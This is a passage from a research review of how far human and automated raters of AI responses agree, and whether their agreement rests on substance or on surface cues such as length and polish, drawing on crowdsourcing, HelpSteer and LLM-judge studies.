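| Reading time per word | 315 ms when raters agreed, 338 ms when they disagreed | 0.006 |
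| Share of words read | 58% when raters agreed, 57% when they disagreed | 0.683 |
| Overlap in the words raters dwelt on | 0.16 when raters agreed, 0.13 when they disagreed | 0.021 |
| Reason ticked | No clear link with agreement | 0.055 |

Raters who agreed had read about as much of the text as those who disagreed, and had gone back to it more often. If they had mostly agreed because they glanced at the same cue, we would expect them to have read less. The re-reading result counts against treating all agreement as shallow, since at least some of these raters seem to have chosen carefully.

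But re-reading doesn't prove that raters checked anything. They re-read the response they chose in 38% of trials and the one they rejected in 25%, and those who re-read anything usually finished on their choice. Many may have already decided and only been confirming their decision. Agreement also went with faster reading and shorter paths, which suggests that the agreed pairs were easier. One response might have been clearly more correct, or just clearly more polished, and the mouse records don't show which.

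Raters don't always reject a strange claim, even when they pay close attention to it. One response to a question about flavourings for beef patties included the claim that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon". The rater lingered over that phrase and chose the response anyway.

People also tended to skip the ends of responses, and they read less of the ones they rejected. If several raters judge mainly by the opening paragraphs, they can all prefer a response that goes wrong later. The researchers found no sign that disagreement was higher when people read less of the text, but one would expect that result if everyone stopped at about the same point.

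The result for ticked reasons is harder to interpret. The researchers describe it as a test of whether shared reasons go with higher agreement, but it has four degrees of freedom, as a comparison of agreement rates across the five options would. Comparing pairs who ticked the same reason with pairs who ticked different ones would involve only one degree of freedom. So the test probably shows, at most, that people agree a little more when they give some reasons than others. It is almost no evidence of whether people who agree have the same reason.

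The researchers also say they corrected the p-values for multiple tests, but the printed values for re-reading, looping and ticked reasons match uncorrected ones. After a correction for ten tests, the results for re-reading and looping would still be significant, but the result for ticked reasons would be far from significant.

PreferRead contains the data for a better comparison, since every choice comes with a reason. Researchers could count how often agreeing raters ticked the same box and compare that with the rate expected by chance. But two raters who both ticked "more helpful" might still have had different reasons, such as one liking the detail and the other the layout.

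### Reasons on pairs where raters disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the reasons behind preference labels in more detail, but only where raters disagreed. They used two large datasets with several raters per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters preferred opposite responses and at least one preference was more than slight. The researchers read samples of these pairs and coded the likely causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair.

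Differences in length and detail were the most common cause of disagreement, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting accounted for 20% and 32%, and factual and other errors for 14% and 24%. The researchers were judging why raters might have disagreed, and the raters' own reasons could have been different.

The coding shows that a surface cue doesn't always produce agreement. People may favour longer answers on average, as the public votes suggested, and still disagree about whether a particular answer is too long. A cue creates fragile agreement only where most raters respond to it in the same way.

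The coding doesn't establish that raters agree when substance decides and disagree when style does, because it includes no pairs on which raters agreed. Length might have played a part in 40% of those pairs too. To find out, researchers would have to code agreed and disagreed pairs without knowing which were which, and preferably collect the raters' own explanations before showing them anyone else's.

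Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a rater's score for correctness almost perfectly matched the same rater's score for overall quality. Raters may care about correctness above everything else, or an overall impression may determine both scores. Hosking and colleagues suspected the second explanation when their raters reported factual errors in text that had only been moved to another prompt.

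The entailment results apply only partly to preference labels. They show that people can reach the same label in different ways, and preference labels probably allow more of this, because two long responses differ in many ways, any of which could be the reason for a choice, and the rater has only two options. The percentages won't transfer, because they depend on the categories and the texts. LiTEx also has no category for "it was longer" or "it sounded sure of itself", so those results can't be used to estimate how often a shared surface cue explains an agreed preference.

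### Different sound reasons and shared shallow ones

Whether raters' reasons match is a separate question from whether the reasons are any good:

| | Reasons concern substance | Reasons follow surface cues |
|---|---|---|
| Same reason | Every rater sees that two phone numbers don't match | Every rater prefers the longer answer |
| Different reasons | Each rater finds a different gap in a caption | One rater likes the headings, another the confident tone |

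The caption example comes from Riedler and colleagues. The caption mentioned a man, a gun and a dog, and the hypothesis was that a hunter was posing with his dog. All five raters chose neutral. Their reasons included that the man might not be a hunter, might not be posing and might not own the dog. Any one of these reasons is enough to make neutral the right label, so a rater who was wrong about one could still have chosen correctly.

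The rater who likes headings and the one who likes a confident tone also have different reasons, but their agreement is much less informative because language models often produce headings, length and confidence together. Raters who each follow a different one of these cues may pick the same response every time, and anyone who counted distinct reasons would mistake their agreement for independent support.

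A labelling team therefore has to check whether each reason is true and relevant to the request. It can't rely on the wording alone, since some of Wu's workers sincerely praised a response they had rejected. An experimenter could change the feature a rater named and see whether new raters choose differently.

If raters agree for several sound reasons, their agreement should survive the loss of one. If the caption called the man a hunter, neutral would still be correct, because nobody would know whether he was posing or whose dog it was. If every rater had relied on length, making the two answers equally long would remove their only shared reason. Agreement based on a sound reason can also break. If the wrong phone number were corrected, every rater should change their label, because the fact they relied on would have changed.

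## Whether asking raters for reasons improves their labels

Raters' explanations can be used to compare how they think, but asking for explanations may also change the labels. Raters who have to give reasons might judge more carefully, and their reasons might make careless raters easier to spot. The reasons might also record what drove each choice. A project could get any one of these benefits without the other two.

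### Copying evidence from a web page

The best evidence comes from research on judging search results, a simpler task than choosing between two chatbot answers. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues paid crowd workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. In one version, workers only chose a rating, from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In another, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support the rating.

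In each version, five workers judged each of the 700 pages. The researchers compared their ratings with official ones from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organised by the US standards institute NIST. The table also draws on *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the same experiment.

| | Rating only | Rating and excerpt |
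|---|---|---|
| One worker matches the official rating (relevant or not) | 65% | 80% |
| Majority of five matches it | 84% | 92% |
| One worker matches it (three levels of relevance) | 47% | 64% |
| Agreement between workers (Fleiss' kappa, relevant or not) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time for experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |
| Pay per page | 5 cents | 5 cents |

The researchers ignored the excerpts when they calculated these figures, so the improvement didn't depend on anyone checking them. Three ratings with excerpts cost 15 cents per page and came close to 90% accuracy, while five ratings without excerpts cost 25 cents and reached 84%.

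The times are for workers who completed at least 20 pages, and newcomers took longer to get used to copying excerpts. In an earlier experiment by Zaidan and colleagues, marking the phrases that supported a label roughly doubled the time. Explaining a preference label might take even longer, since the rater has to write a reason for choosing between two long answers instead of copying an excerpt.

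### Careful judging or fewer careless workers

The gain in accuracy could mean that workers judged more carefully or that careless workers stayed away. The experiment ran on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people choose their own tasks. Someone who wants to click at random can easily do so when a task asks only for a rating. Finding a plausible excerpt takes about as much effort as doing the job properly, so that person may look for other work. Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have avoided or abandoned the version with excerpts because it paid the same as the version without them.

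The excerpt requirement seems to have kept out some poor work. Combining the ratings with the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each worker's reliability and gives more weight to the better workers, raised accuracy from 84% to 86% for ratings alone but left it at 92% for ratings with excerpts, perhaps because there were fewer bad workers to discount.

Differences in experience don't seem to explain the gain. In the 43% of the data that wasn't later lost, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 74.7% among newcomers and from 63% to 78.5% among experienced workers. But careful newcomers could still have replaced careless ones. To test this, researchers could randomly assign workers to a version of the task with or without excerpts and count how many quit, or have the same people judge some pages with excerpts and some without.

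The pay is also somewhat uncertain. The 2016 and 2020 papers report that every version paid five cents, but a follow-up, *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018), describes its own five-cent pay as a cut from ten. This may refer to the pilot, which did pay ten cents for ratings with excerpts. If the main experiment also paid ten cents for those ratings, higher pay could explain some of the improvement.

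The agreement figures are hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. If individual workers are right 80% of the time but the majority of five is right 92% of the time, many of the wrong votes must have been outvoted. With two possible labels, that limits agreement between two workers to 82%, or a kappa of 0.64, well below the reported 0.79. For ratings without excerpts, the limit is 0.43 and the reported figure is 0.61. The researchers took the majority on the original four-point scale, which loosens these limits, but even if every tie went to the correct label, the limit with excerpts would rise only to about 0.76. At least one set of figures is therefore probably wrong, or doesn't measure what it appears to, although both show an improvement.

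### Keeping labels whose excerpts overlap

McDonnell and colleagues also used the excerpts to decide which ratings to keep. For each page, a program scored how much text each pair of excerpts had in common, on a scale from 0 to 1. It rounded the highest score down to the nearest tenth and kept every rating whose excerpt was at least that similar to another one. If the highest score were 0.67, for example, the threshold would be 0.6. The majority of the remaining ratings was right on 96% of pages, up from 92%.

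The 2018 follow-up collected almost 25,000 ratings, all with excerpts, for 4,991 pages from a later year of TREC. This time the same filter lowered accuracy, from 79.9% to 77.9% with majority voting and from 79.8% to 74.9% with Dawid-Skene. The two experiments differed in several ways, including the choice of pages, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

Filtering by overlap could even favour fragile agreement, because workers can notice the same text when it is the wrong text to rely on. The researchers expected excerpts to overlap because workers paid by the page have an incentive to copy the first plausible passage they find. Suppose four workers copy a promising opening paragraph, and a fifth reads on and finds that the page is about something else. The fifth worker's excerpt doesn't match the others, so the filter removes the only rating based on the whole page.

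Every version of the follow-up asked for excerpts, so it can't confirm the benefit found in the first experiment. It does show that other details of the task can matter. On a sample of 370 pages, letting workers finish one search topic before starting another raised accuracy from 67.3% to 78.1%, a bigger gain than excerpts produced for the majority vote of five workers in the first experiment.

### Written reasons in preference data

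Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets apply the same idea to preference labels. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five raters compared each pair of responses, chose a score from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and wrote a justification. The scale had no zero because the researchers wanted raters to look harder for differences instead of calling a tie. The researchers told raters to prioritise how well a response followed the request, then its correctness, formatting and clarity, and to search the internet when they were unsure of a fact.

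The researchers then filtered the scores in three steps:

1. They kept the three most similar scores for each pair of responses.
2. They dropped the pair if those three scores were more than two points apart, which removed 10% of pairs.
3. They averaged the three scores and dropped the pair if the result rounded to zero, as it did for 22%.

Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.489 before filtering. It rose to 0.843 after the second step and 0.878 after the third. Wang and colleagues interpret the final figure as good reliability.

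But the filter would produce high agreement from almost any scores. If five people rate a pair, at least three must prefer the same response, and three scores on the same side of the scale can't be more than two points apart. The second step therefore never removes a pair with five ratings. Suppose three raters choose 2, favouring a confident answer, and two others look up the answer's main claim, find that it is false and choose −3. The filter keeps the three 2s, which agree perfectly, and discards the scores from the two raters who checked the claim.

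Even random scores would look reliable after this filtering. If three raters chose among the six scores at random and the team dropped every pair whose scores were more than two points apart, the kappa for the remaining pairs would be about 0.8 (0.76 or 0.83, depending on whether −1 to 1 counts as one step or two). The unfiltered 0.489 is therefore the better measure of how much these raters agreed, and it shows that they weren't guessing.

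The filter used only the numbers, although the justifications could have helped. If a rater noted that an answer's main claim was false, that would be a good reason to look again before discarding the score. All the raters had to write justifications, so there is no comparison group to show whether writing them improved the raters' choices. The final kappa is higher than the 0.791 for helpfulness scores in the original HelpSteer2 data, but those raters were answering a different question on a different scale.

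### What a project can learn by reading the reasons

Asking raters for reasons can make mistakes in their labels easier to spot. In the search experiment, one worker marked a page "definitely not relevant" to someone looking for a dog to adopt, but the excerpt the worker copied was about rescue dogs that needed new homes. A second worker saw the contradiction and corrected the rating.

Reasons can also help researchers find errors in the answer key. For the 2018 follow-up, two of the researchers examined 200 pages on which the crowd's combined rating differed from the official one. They agreed with the official rating on only 51.5% of these pages. On 21.5% they thought the official assessor had made a mistake, and on another 20% they attributed the difference to subjective considerations. The official ratings came without reasons. In the 2016 pilot, this had left the researchers unable to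 work out why one set of official ratings matched neither the crowd's judgements nor their own, so they gave up on that set.

When raters give excerpts, a program can catch some careless work by checking that the text appears on the page. Free-text reasons need a human reader, and a rater can have a chatbot write a fluent one in seconds. Software that detects AI-written text may help, but only in some cases. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports an experiment on literary writing in which a detector called Pangram caught 97% of the passages that chatbots wrote from ordinary prompts and never flagged human writing. It caught only 3% of the passages from models further trained on a single author's books. A careless rater is unlikely to train a model this way, but the passages ran to as many as 450 words, and a one-sentence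 reason gives a detector much less text to analyze.

Written reasons may be most useful for distinguishing careless raters from those with unusual tastes. The college-educated general readers in the same experiment agreed barely more than chance about which passage was better written, with a kappa of 0.08. A project that screened raters by agreement might have removed many of them. As a group, however, they clearly favoured the chatbots' passages over the human ones, which random clicking wouldn't produce. Asking each reader to write a sentence about what they liked could show whether a label reflected an unusual taste or a failure to read the passages.

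### When raters see each other's arguments

McDonnell and colleagues also tried showing one worker's reason to another. Reviewers saw a page with the first worker's rating and excerpt, then confirmed or changed the rating and explained why. They corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones. A first worker and four reviewers together were right on 96% of pages.

The reviewers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.85, but their judgements weren't independent because they had all seen the same rating and excerpt. A shared starting point can produce agreement by itself. However, the reviewers didn't just defer to the first worker, or they would have kept that worker's errors.

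Crowdsourcing systems such as MicroTalk (2016) and Cicero (2019) have workers exchange arguments before a final label. This could test whether a judgement survives a counterargument, but only if the workers disagree. If every rater picks the longer answer, nobody will argue for the shorter one, so a project that wanted to test such agreement would have to supply the counterargument itself.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, did something close to this with everyday common-sense questions. They took 100 questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against each answer. People rated how plausible an answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading one or both arguments about it. Ratings without arguments came from an earlier study. The table averages the results over the two sets of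 questions.

| Arguments shown | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.9 |
| For | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.0 |
| Against | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.1 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.2 |

Every kind of argument narrowed the gap between the ratings of correct and wrong answers, compared with ratings made without arguments. Part of this difference may be because the ratings without arguments came from different people at a different time. Supporting arguments even lowered the ratings of correct answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that calling something obvious "plausible" can make it sound less certain than it is.

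These results make it harder to interpret a change of mind, because a rater who is persuaded by a counterargument may have been right at first. Arguments against correct answers lowered their ratings by 1.2 points, compared with 0.5 for wrong answers. But wrong answers started nearer the bottom of the scale. As a share of how far the ratings could fall, the drops were 38% and 34%, so the arguments were about equally persuasive whether the answer was correct or wrong.

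An argument can also create fragile agreement, because raters who all read it will tend to move their ratings in the same direction even if none of them has checked anything. This risk is smaller with excerpts, which are evidence from the page itself, than with arguments like GPT-4o's, which only pointed out circumstances that might make an answer more or less likely. A project can limit the problem by collecting each rater's label before showing them anyone else's reasons. Comparing those labels with the final ones would then show how many raters changed their minds, and in which direction.

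### Why a fluent reason may not be the real one

Of the three possible benefits, evidence is weakest for the idea that raters' reasons show why they made their choices. Raters usually write the reason after choosing, and people can write a convincing reason for a choice they never made, as Wu's swaps showed.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a later Nvidia dataset, reports that 49.4% of raters' justifications contained a keyword linked to correctness, such as "accurate", and 31.2% contained one linked to length. These figures show which qualities raters thought worth mentioning, but not how many raters checked the facts or were swayed by length without realising it.

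What raters mention also depends on what the project asks for. HelpSteer3's instructions limited justifications to one or two sentences, and its justifications were less than half as long as those in HelpSteer2. They also mentioned each quality less often, probably because there was less room. Raters who compared code mentioned complexity more often than other raters, which the researchers attribute to instructions that stressed coding style. Those raters may well have followed the instructions when they chose, but they could also have borrowed the wording to explain a choice made on other grounds.

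Raters are unlikely to mention some influences when they justify a preference. In HelpSteer2, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters favoured whichever response they read last. If reading order caused the difference, few raters would have known to mention it.

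Wang and colleagues also provide an indirect test of how informative the justifications are. They trained one model to name the better response and another to write out a rater's justification before naming it. On RewardBench, a test of how often a model picks the better of two responses, the first scored 90.0 and the second 88.1. The lower score is only weak evidence that the justifications failed to capture what made a response better, because writing a justification is harder than naming a winner, and the researchers warn that their dataset was small and the justifications unstructured.

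Asking for evidence that someone else can check avoids some of these problems. A rater could copy the sentence that contains an error and link to a source that contradicts it. A reviewer could then confirm that the error was real, but still wouldn't know whether it had decided the rater's choice.

Asking raters to quote a passage as their reason works poorly when the problem is an omission. Kutlu and colleagues point out that a single passage can prove a page relevant but can't prove that the rest of the page is irrelevant. Some of their workers wrote "N/A" when asked for a passage. A rater who prefers one answer because the other leaves out a filing deadline has the same difficulty. Omissions were also the errors that raters in Park and colleagues' experiment were least likely to notice. A project could ask raters to list what a good answer needs before they read either response, so that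 they can check both responses against the list for omissions.

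## Automated judges that agree on polished text

Raters who list what a good text needs before they read it might be less swayed by polish. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had automated judges do something similar, then checked whether the judges still agreed. They propose this as a test of whether the original agreement rested on surface cues. All of their raters were language models and they had no human reference labels, so their results can't show which scores were right or how people would respond to the same procedure.

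### How the test works

Song and colleagues had 32 language models each complete the same 100 tasks from WritingBench, a benchmark that covers fields such as literature, education and finance. Three judges (Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored each text from 1 to 10 on five criteria that WritingBench supplies for that task. Each judge scored every text at 11 settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, for a total of 105,600 evaluations.

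The researchers then introduced a four-step procedure called MERG (Metacognitive Enhanced Rubric Generation):

1. The judge writes down what it knows about the task, such as the conventions of the genre and the signs of good and poor work.
2. It lists biases it might have, for example towards length or formatting, and ways to counter them.
3. It writes a rubric with five criteria specific to the task. For a Gothic horror story, these included "Atmospheric Dread Construction" and "The Uncanny Familiar".
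4. It scores the text on each criterion, cites evidence from the text and checks whether any of the listed biases affected the scores.

The judge doesn't look anything up, so the added knowledge is only what it can already recall. The result of the test is a difference:

change in agreement = average correlation between judges with MERG − average correlation without it

If the change is negative, Song and colleagues infer that the judges had agreed because of shared surface cues. They ran MERG only on texts by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, the two models with the highest average scores. The test therefore covers 200 texts, and the 105,600 evaluations all come from ordinary judging.

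### A pitch deck for a banned business

The paper's main example is a pitch deck for a Chinese education start-up. According to the paper, the company sold private tutoring for schoolchildren, a business that China's "Double Reduction" policy had banned in 2021. In ordinary judging, Gemini gave the deck 9.9 and praised its formatting, and Claude gave it 9.3 and praised its professional tone. With MERG, Claude and GPT criticised the deck for ignoring the policy and gave it 6.5 and 3.7 respectively, but Gemini still gave it 9.9.

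We would expect Claude's change if polish had hidden a serious flaw. But the original consensus was probably weaker than Song and colleagues suggest. They write that the judges all gave scores above 9, but they don't print GPT's first score, and the average scores they print for three of the criteria are 8.7, 8.7 and 7.3. If these averages cover all three judges and the five criteria count equally, GPT's first score must have been below 8.

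It is also unclear what the deck proposed. The excerpt in the paper projects revenue from after-school tutoring, but Claude and GPT both described a vocational education company, which the ban may not have covered. Gemini praised the deck for turning policy constraints into an advantage, while the other two judges said it didn't address the policy, so at least one judge must have misread the deck.

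The judges' agreement is more convincing in another case because it concerns substance. With MERG, all three noticed the same checkable error, made-up overseas figures in a financial report on a gaming company, and their scores fell between 4.5 and 4.7. However, they had already given the report an average of only 5.0 for financial accuracy without MERG, so at least one of them had probably noticed a problem.

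Measuring only agreement can miss a reversal in raters' preferences. Suppose 90% of raters prefer the more polished of two business plans, then learn that the polished plan describes an illegal business, and 90% now prefer the other plan. Two raters chosen at random agree 82% of the time both before and after, so agreement does not change even though the majority preference has reversed. Agreement falls only if some raters miss the new fact or give it less weight than others do. A test for fragile agreement therefore has to record whether the judgements changed.

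### Agreement on rankings and on single texts

In ordinary judging, the three judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.99. But their scores for individual texts by the same model correlated at only 0.72 on average. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which also counts differences in leniency between judges as disagreement, was 0.67. The lower figures matter more for training, which uses scores for single texts.

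Averaging alone would produce the gap between 0.99 and 0.72 that Song and colleagues call a paradox. The models' average scores ranged from 1.2 to 7.8, and because each average covers 100 texts, most disagreements about individual texts cancel out. Suppose a judge's scores for one model's texts have a standard deviation of two points, and disagreements on different texts are unrelated. A correlation of 0.72 on single texts would then rise to more than 0.99 on model averages, and even a correlation of 0.24 would rise to about 0.99.

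High agreement on a ranking is weak evidence of what the judges respond to. *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, reports a concordance of 0.984 among four judges' rankings and takes this as a sign that they respond to real differences in quality. They may well do so, but a shared bias could produce equally high agreement.

Comparing the judges' rankings with human votes is more informative. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) did this for five judges and nine systems. The rank correlation with the human votes was 0.889 for two judges, 0.667 for two others and 0.167 for the fifth. But nine systems were too few to tell from the rankings alone whether the judges disagreed with people systematically or at random.

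Song and colleagues also found that judges tended to agree less on texts by better models. They suggest that judges can all see the flaws in a bad text but rely on surface cues when a text is good. But if the judges shared those cues, they should have agreed more on polished texts. A simpler explanation is that a good model's texts may vary less in quality, and correlations tend to be lower when there is less variation.

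### More knowledge or different rubrics

With MERG, the average correlation between judges fell from 0.643 to 0.426 on DeepSeek-R1's texts and from 0.667 to 0.529 on Qwen3-235B's. It fell in all ten conditions that Song and colleagues report. They calculated a p-value of less than 0.001 by treating these conditions as independent, although the conditions reuse the same texts and judges. Gemini's leniency doesn't explain the whole fall, because Claude and GPT also agreed less with each other.

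However, MERG changed two things at once. In ordinary judging, all three judges used the same WritingBench criteria. With MERG, each judge recalled relevant knowledge and also wrote its own rubric. Two judges with different rubrics will often give different scores even if they recall the same facts and detect the same flaws.

The researchers tested several versions of MERG in which the judges shared more of the rubric:

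| Condition | What the judges shared | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | WritingBench's criteria | 0.643 | 0.667 |
| MERG, main comparison | Nothing | 0.426 | 0.529 |
| MERG, later comparison | Nothing | 0.224 | 0.254 |
| MERG with common headings | The names of five criteria | 0.543 | 0.702 |
| MERG with Claude's rubric | The whole rubric | 0.606 | 0.649 |
| MERG with a fixed rubric | The whole rubric, reused at every temperature | 0.589 | 0.591 |

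When the judges were given common headings for their rubrics, agreement recovered most of the way to its level in ordinary judging, and for Qwen3-235B it rose above that level. Averaged over the two models, agreement was 0.03 lower than in ordinary judging, compared with 0.18 lower in the main comparison. The judges still wrote their own criteria under each heading and, as far as the description shows, still recalled relevant knowledge first, so most of the original fall seems to come from separate rubrics.

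Song and colleagues instead argue that common headings lead judges to rely on shared surface cues again, and that much of the agreement reported for automated judges comes from shared rubrics. This is possible, since the headings were generic (Content, Style, Structure, Language and Creativity) and several concern presentation. But the same theory explains both the fall in agreement and its return. To support it, the researchers would have to show that judges with common headings missed more real flaws than judges with their own rubrics.

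Song and colleagues also estimate that rubric structure accounts for 62% of total agreement. Common headings raised the average correlation from 0.24 to 0.62, and the increase is 62% of the final figure. The share falls to 23% if the baseline is the main comparison, where the judges also wrote their own rubrics. They don't explain why two seemingly identical conditions gave such different results.

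Other work supports their broader point that agreement depends on the criteria. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two automated judges scored the same 26 answers. Their rank correlation was 0.81 on whether an answer combined at least two papers, which a judge can check by counting, but close to zero on how well grounded the answer was. The sample is small, but the contrast shows how much a clear definition can matter.

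### Differences between fields

The main argument against other explanations is that MERG's effect differed between fields. Agreement rose by 0.22 in education and 0.27 in academic writing, but fell by 0.06 in literature. Song and colleagues reason that random noise would have lowered agreement in every field. They say that knowledge gave the judges common standards in fields that have them and exposed real differences of taste in literature.

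These results are evidence against pure noise, but separate rubrics could produce the same pattern. Three judges will probably write similar criteria for an academic abstract, while their criteria for a horror story may have little in common. The samples are also small, with 12 to 19 tasks per field. A correlation of 0.6 from 16 texts has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.84. Using the same texts in both conditions and averaging over several pairs of judges would make the estimated changes more precise than this interval suggests.

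The changes within fields are also hard to reconcile with the overall result. Overall agreement fell by 0.178 at temperature zero, the setting used for the field comparison. The largest fall in the fields that Song and colleagues describe was 0.06, so no average of those changes could be a fall of 0.178.

Both results could be true, because the overall correlation depends on score differences between fields as well as the correlations within them. Suppose two judges' scores correlate at 0.5 within each of two equally common fields, and both judges score one field two standard deviations higher than the other. Their correlation over all texts is 0.75. If the correlation within each field then rises to 0.6 but the judges stop scoring one field higher, the overall correlation falls to 0.60. The fall would come from a change in how the judges score essays relative to business plans, for example,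 and not from new disagreements about individual essays.

The results by language show a similar mismatch. The four changes, for two models in English and Chinese, average −0.06. The mismatch may arise because Song and colleagues base some correlations on a text's average score and others on its scores for individual criteria. If two judges write their own criteria, the first criterion on one list may have nothing to do with the first on the other, so correlations between individual criteria would be low even if the judges agreed about the text. This could also explain the low agreement in the later comparison. The paper doesn't make clear which method produced these figures.

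### What reference labels would add

Song and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that MERG's scores are better and not just different. They trained two reward models, one on preferences from ordinary judging and one on preferences from MERG. With the first, the "true quality" of the output began to decline after 400 training steps; with the second, it did not decline until step 1,200. They call the experiment preliminary, and without human labels it is hard to know what "true quality" means.

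Reference labels can show when judges agree on a wrong answer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses with trusted labels. The judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of judges:

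effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues caution that this figure measures lost information and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. The majority was right on 93% of these pairs.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an even larger loss of independence, with nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The judges labelled 1,000 entailment items, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority vote of 100 people on each item. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges of the same accuracy would have matched it 99.99% of the time. People disagreed about many of these items, so some of the judges' errors may be reasonable readings.

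Neither experiment shows that surface cues caused the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that judges agreed with each other more than with reference labels. It lists possible causes, such as reading the rubric too literally, similar training and a reluctance to give top marks, but says its data can't separate them. A shared preference for polished text is another possibility.

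### A version with human raters

To run this test with people, researchers would have to vary knowledge and rubrics separately. They could give some raters the same rubric and randomly assign each of them to read a relevant fact, such as the tutoring ban, or an irrelevant one of the same length. Other raters could write their own rubrics, with or without the relevant fact. Song and colleagues' design lacked one of these combinations, separate rubrics without added knowledge.

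The texts should include equally polished ones with and without a serious flaw. Otherwise, raters who only became harsher after reading a fact sheet would look better informed. Specialists who took no part in the rating could confirm the flaws beforehand. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) uses a related design in which automated judges score the same tasks with and without the correct answer.

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) is the closest experiment with people. It used vague requests such as "Is coffee good for you?", where the best answer depends on who is asking. Some raters saw only the request and two responses. Others also saw up to ten follow-up questions with the user's answers, for example that the user had high blood pressure. Three people judged each pair.

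When raters had this context for the same kind of general responses, the average share who sided with the majority rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Across human and automated raters, context also reduced the share of justifications that GPT-4o classified as about surface features, such as style or length, by 5 to 7 points. Among human raters, the model that won most often changed only when the models, as well as the raters, had seen the context before writing their responses.

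Malaviya and colleagues presented the context as a checklist, and raters had to mark whether each response met every item before choosing one. The checklist gave raters a shared rubric as well as new information, and agreement rose. Agreement fell when Song and colleagues combined new information with separate rubrics, so neither experiment isolates the effect of information. Malaviya and colleagues also used different raters with and without context, so they can't show whether any rater changed their mind.

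Other experiments with people suggest that more information can raise or lower agreement. In *Context Does Matter* (2024), crowd workers judging a dialogue system agreed more when they saw some of the earlier conversation, but slightly less when they saw all of it. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019), workers agreed less about the emotion in a recording when they heard the recordings in context instead of in random order. A fall in agreement after raters learn more therefore does not by itself show that they had relied on surface cues.

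A shared rubric doesn't guarantee agreement among people either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists practised using the same rubric for 90 minutes, then scored 360 responses to mental health prompts. The single-rater intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across eight criteria. Agreement was lowest on whether a response was clear about the limits of AI. On that criterion, one psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a score of 2 and explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

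Both psychiatrists had expert knowledge and a considered reason for their scores. If researchers ran a human version of the test with experts like these, they would have to measure the experts' disagreements before adding any new facts, and ask them afterwards how they had interpreted each criterion. Otherwise, the researchers could conclude that the new facts had ended a shallow agreement, when the experts had long held different professional standards.

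## Checking a judge's reasons against an expert's

An automated judge can pick the same response as an expert for entirely different reasons. Agreement on the label doesn't show whether this has happened, so *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also compares the reasons. Its method, MetaJudge, measures how many of the human raters' reasons a judge produces on its own.

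### Matching reasons one to one

The human reasons are the raters' justifications in HelpSteer3. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 pairs, split equally between general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 rewrote the raters' comments on each pair as a list of separate, checkable points, dropping vague remarks and merging duplicates. The researchers kept only pairs with three to seven points, and the average was 4.4.

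The judge reads the same pair, lists its reasons in order of importance and gives a verdict. A second language model then compares the judge's list with the human's. It scores each human reason from 0 (the judge missed it or mentioned it only vaguely) to 1 (the judge found it in full). Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human reason, so a single broad complaint can't match several.

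rationale consistency = average over all pairs of (total match score / number of human reasons)

A judge that fully matches two of four human reasons and half-matches a third scores 2.5 / 4, or about 63%, on that pair.

A judge loses points for missing a reason the human raters gave, but not for inventing a false one. It could find all four of the raters' points, report an error that neither response contains, and still score 100%.

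### Two judges and one set of adverts

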